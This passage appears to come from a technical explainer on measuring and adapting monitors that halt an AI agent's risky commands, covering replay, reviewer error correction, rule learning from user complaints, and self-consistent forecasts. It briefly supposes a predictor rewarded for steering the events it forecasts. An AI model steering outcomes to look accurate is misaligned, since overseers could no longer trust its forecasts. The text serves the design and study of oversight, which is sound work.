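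How long such tests should continue depends on how much later rewards matter. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a decision-maker who sees an outcome only after accepting a case, and whose cases all look alike. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy can eventually stop accepting cases, after which the decision-maker learns nothing more, even if stopping was a mistake. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting. A company that cares mainly about the next year may therefore have good reasons to keep a halt that a longer test would show to be pointless.

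Random release is hard to defend for commands that could do irreversible damage, but developers can restrict it to low-stakes flagged commands, such as deleting files that have a recent backup. The results show how often the monitor raises false alarms about those commands. They don't give the harm rate for deleting files without a backup, but developers can use the known outcomes to check the methods that never let a command run.

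#### Replaying and reviewing

One such method is to replay each halted command in a copy of the project, as in the sandbox experiments. In the running example this takes only 160 replays per 10,000 cases, but someone still has to judge whether any lost work mattered.

The other method is to ask a skilled person whether each halted command would have caused harm. The answer doesn't depend on a later event, so the monitor's interference can't distort it in the way it distorts outcomes. The reviewer makes mistakes, though. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the commands that would have caused harm and wrongly condemns 10% of the others. Of the 160 halted commands, 32 would have caused harm, and the reviewer marks about 42, or 26%. An analyst who knows the two error rates can correct this:

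(26% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 20%

To measure reviewers' error rates, the developer can mix in commands that ran and whose outcomes are known, without telling reviewers which ones they are. The correction assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rates on halted commands. It also divides by the difference between the rates at which reviewers condemn harmful and harmless commands, so it is useless when careless reviewers condemn both almost equally often.

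### Learning from users' complaints

LiSA, Kim and colleagues' method for adapting a monitor using sparse user reports, avoids some of these problems by leaving the underlying monitor unchanged. It turns reports into written rules and keeps them in a separate memory, so a developer can remove a bad rule without retraining. For each general rule, it counts the reports that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c. It models the rule's accuracy with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and uses a low percentile of that distribution as a confidence score. At the fifth percentile, a rule with no contradicting reports scores 22% if one report supports it and 76% if ten do. The monitor uses a rule only if the rule's score passes a threshold.

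This protects against rules based on too few reports, but not against one-sided reporting. For example, when a rule to halt commands that discard uncommitted changes in hazardous cases prevents a harm, nobody reports the success. Suppose users complain about one in ten of the 160 halts and report half of the eight harms that still occur. The rule then has 16 contradicting reports and four supporting ones, and its score is about 10%. The system would stop consulting the rule even though it had prevented 32 harms.

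Kim and colleagues' simulations gave feedback only on the monitor's actual mistakes, apart from randomly flipped labels in the noise tests, so they did not include a stream of complaints about correct halts. The method allows separate thresholds for rules that permit and rules that refuse, so an operator can require much more evidence to loosen the monitor than to tighten it. The operator can also have someone review complaints about halts before they count.

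### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

A predictor could also take its own influence into account before it answers. Bengio and colleagues build this into their theoretical design, which treats the release of a forecast as an action with consequences. They ask that a released probability q satisfy

q = Q(harm | situation, do(release q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In words, q must still be the right forecast once people have reacted to it. Several values may meet this condition, or none.

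The running example has no consistent forecast if the software halts 80% of hazardous commands whenever the forecast is 10% or more. A forecast of 20% triggers halts that lower the harm rate to 4%, but a forecast of 4% triggers no halts, so the harm rate stays at 20%. This contradiction made the retrained monitors alternate. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding software release a value as close to consistent as possible. Here that value is 10%, which triggers the halts and is six percentage points above the resulting harm rate of 4%.

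Two different forecasts can also each be consistent with the outcome they lead to. Suppose a long data migration causes harm 5% of the time if it runs to the end and 30% of the time if it is interrupted, and the software interrupts it whenever the forecast is 10% or more. A forecast of either 5% or 30% would then be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the surrounding software, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit and can choose the safer forecast.

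A consistent forecast isn't necessarily protective. If the software halted a share of hazardous commands equal to five times the forecast, the only consistent forecast would be 10%. The software would then halt half of the commands, and 20 of the 200 would cause harm, compared with eight when the monitor halts 80%. For a safety monitor, the more useful part of the design is that it compares the harm expected if an action goes ahead with the harm expected if the system abstains. Both are estimates of what an action would do, and neither depends on how willing the monitor is to halt.

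Bengio and colleagues also forbid using deployment outcomes as a signal within the same training run, so that training never rewards a predictor for steering events. Those outcomes may enter the dataset for a later run as ordinary observations. This rule addresses the predictor's incentives, but it doesn't show what halted commands would have done. To learn that, the later predictor still needs data from replays, reviews or commands that ran.
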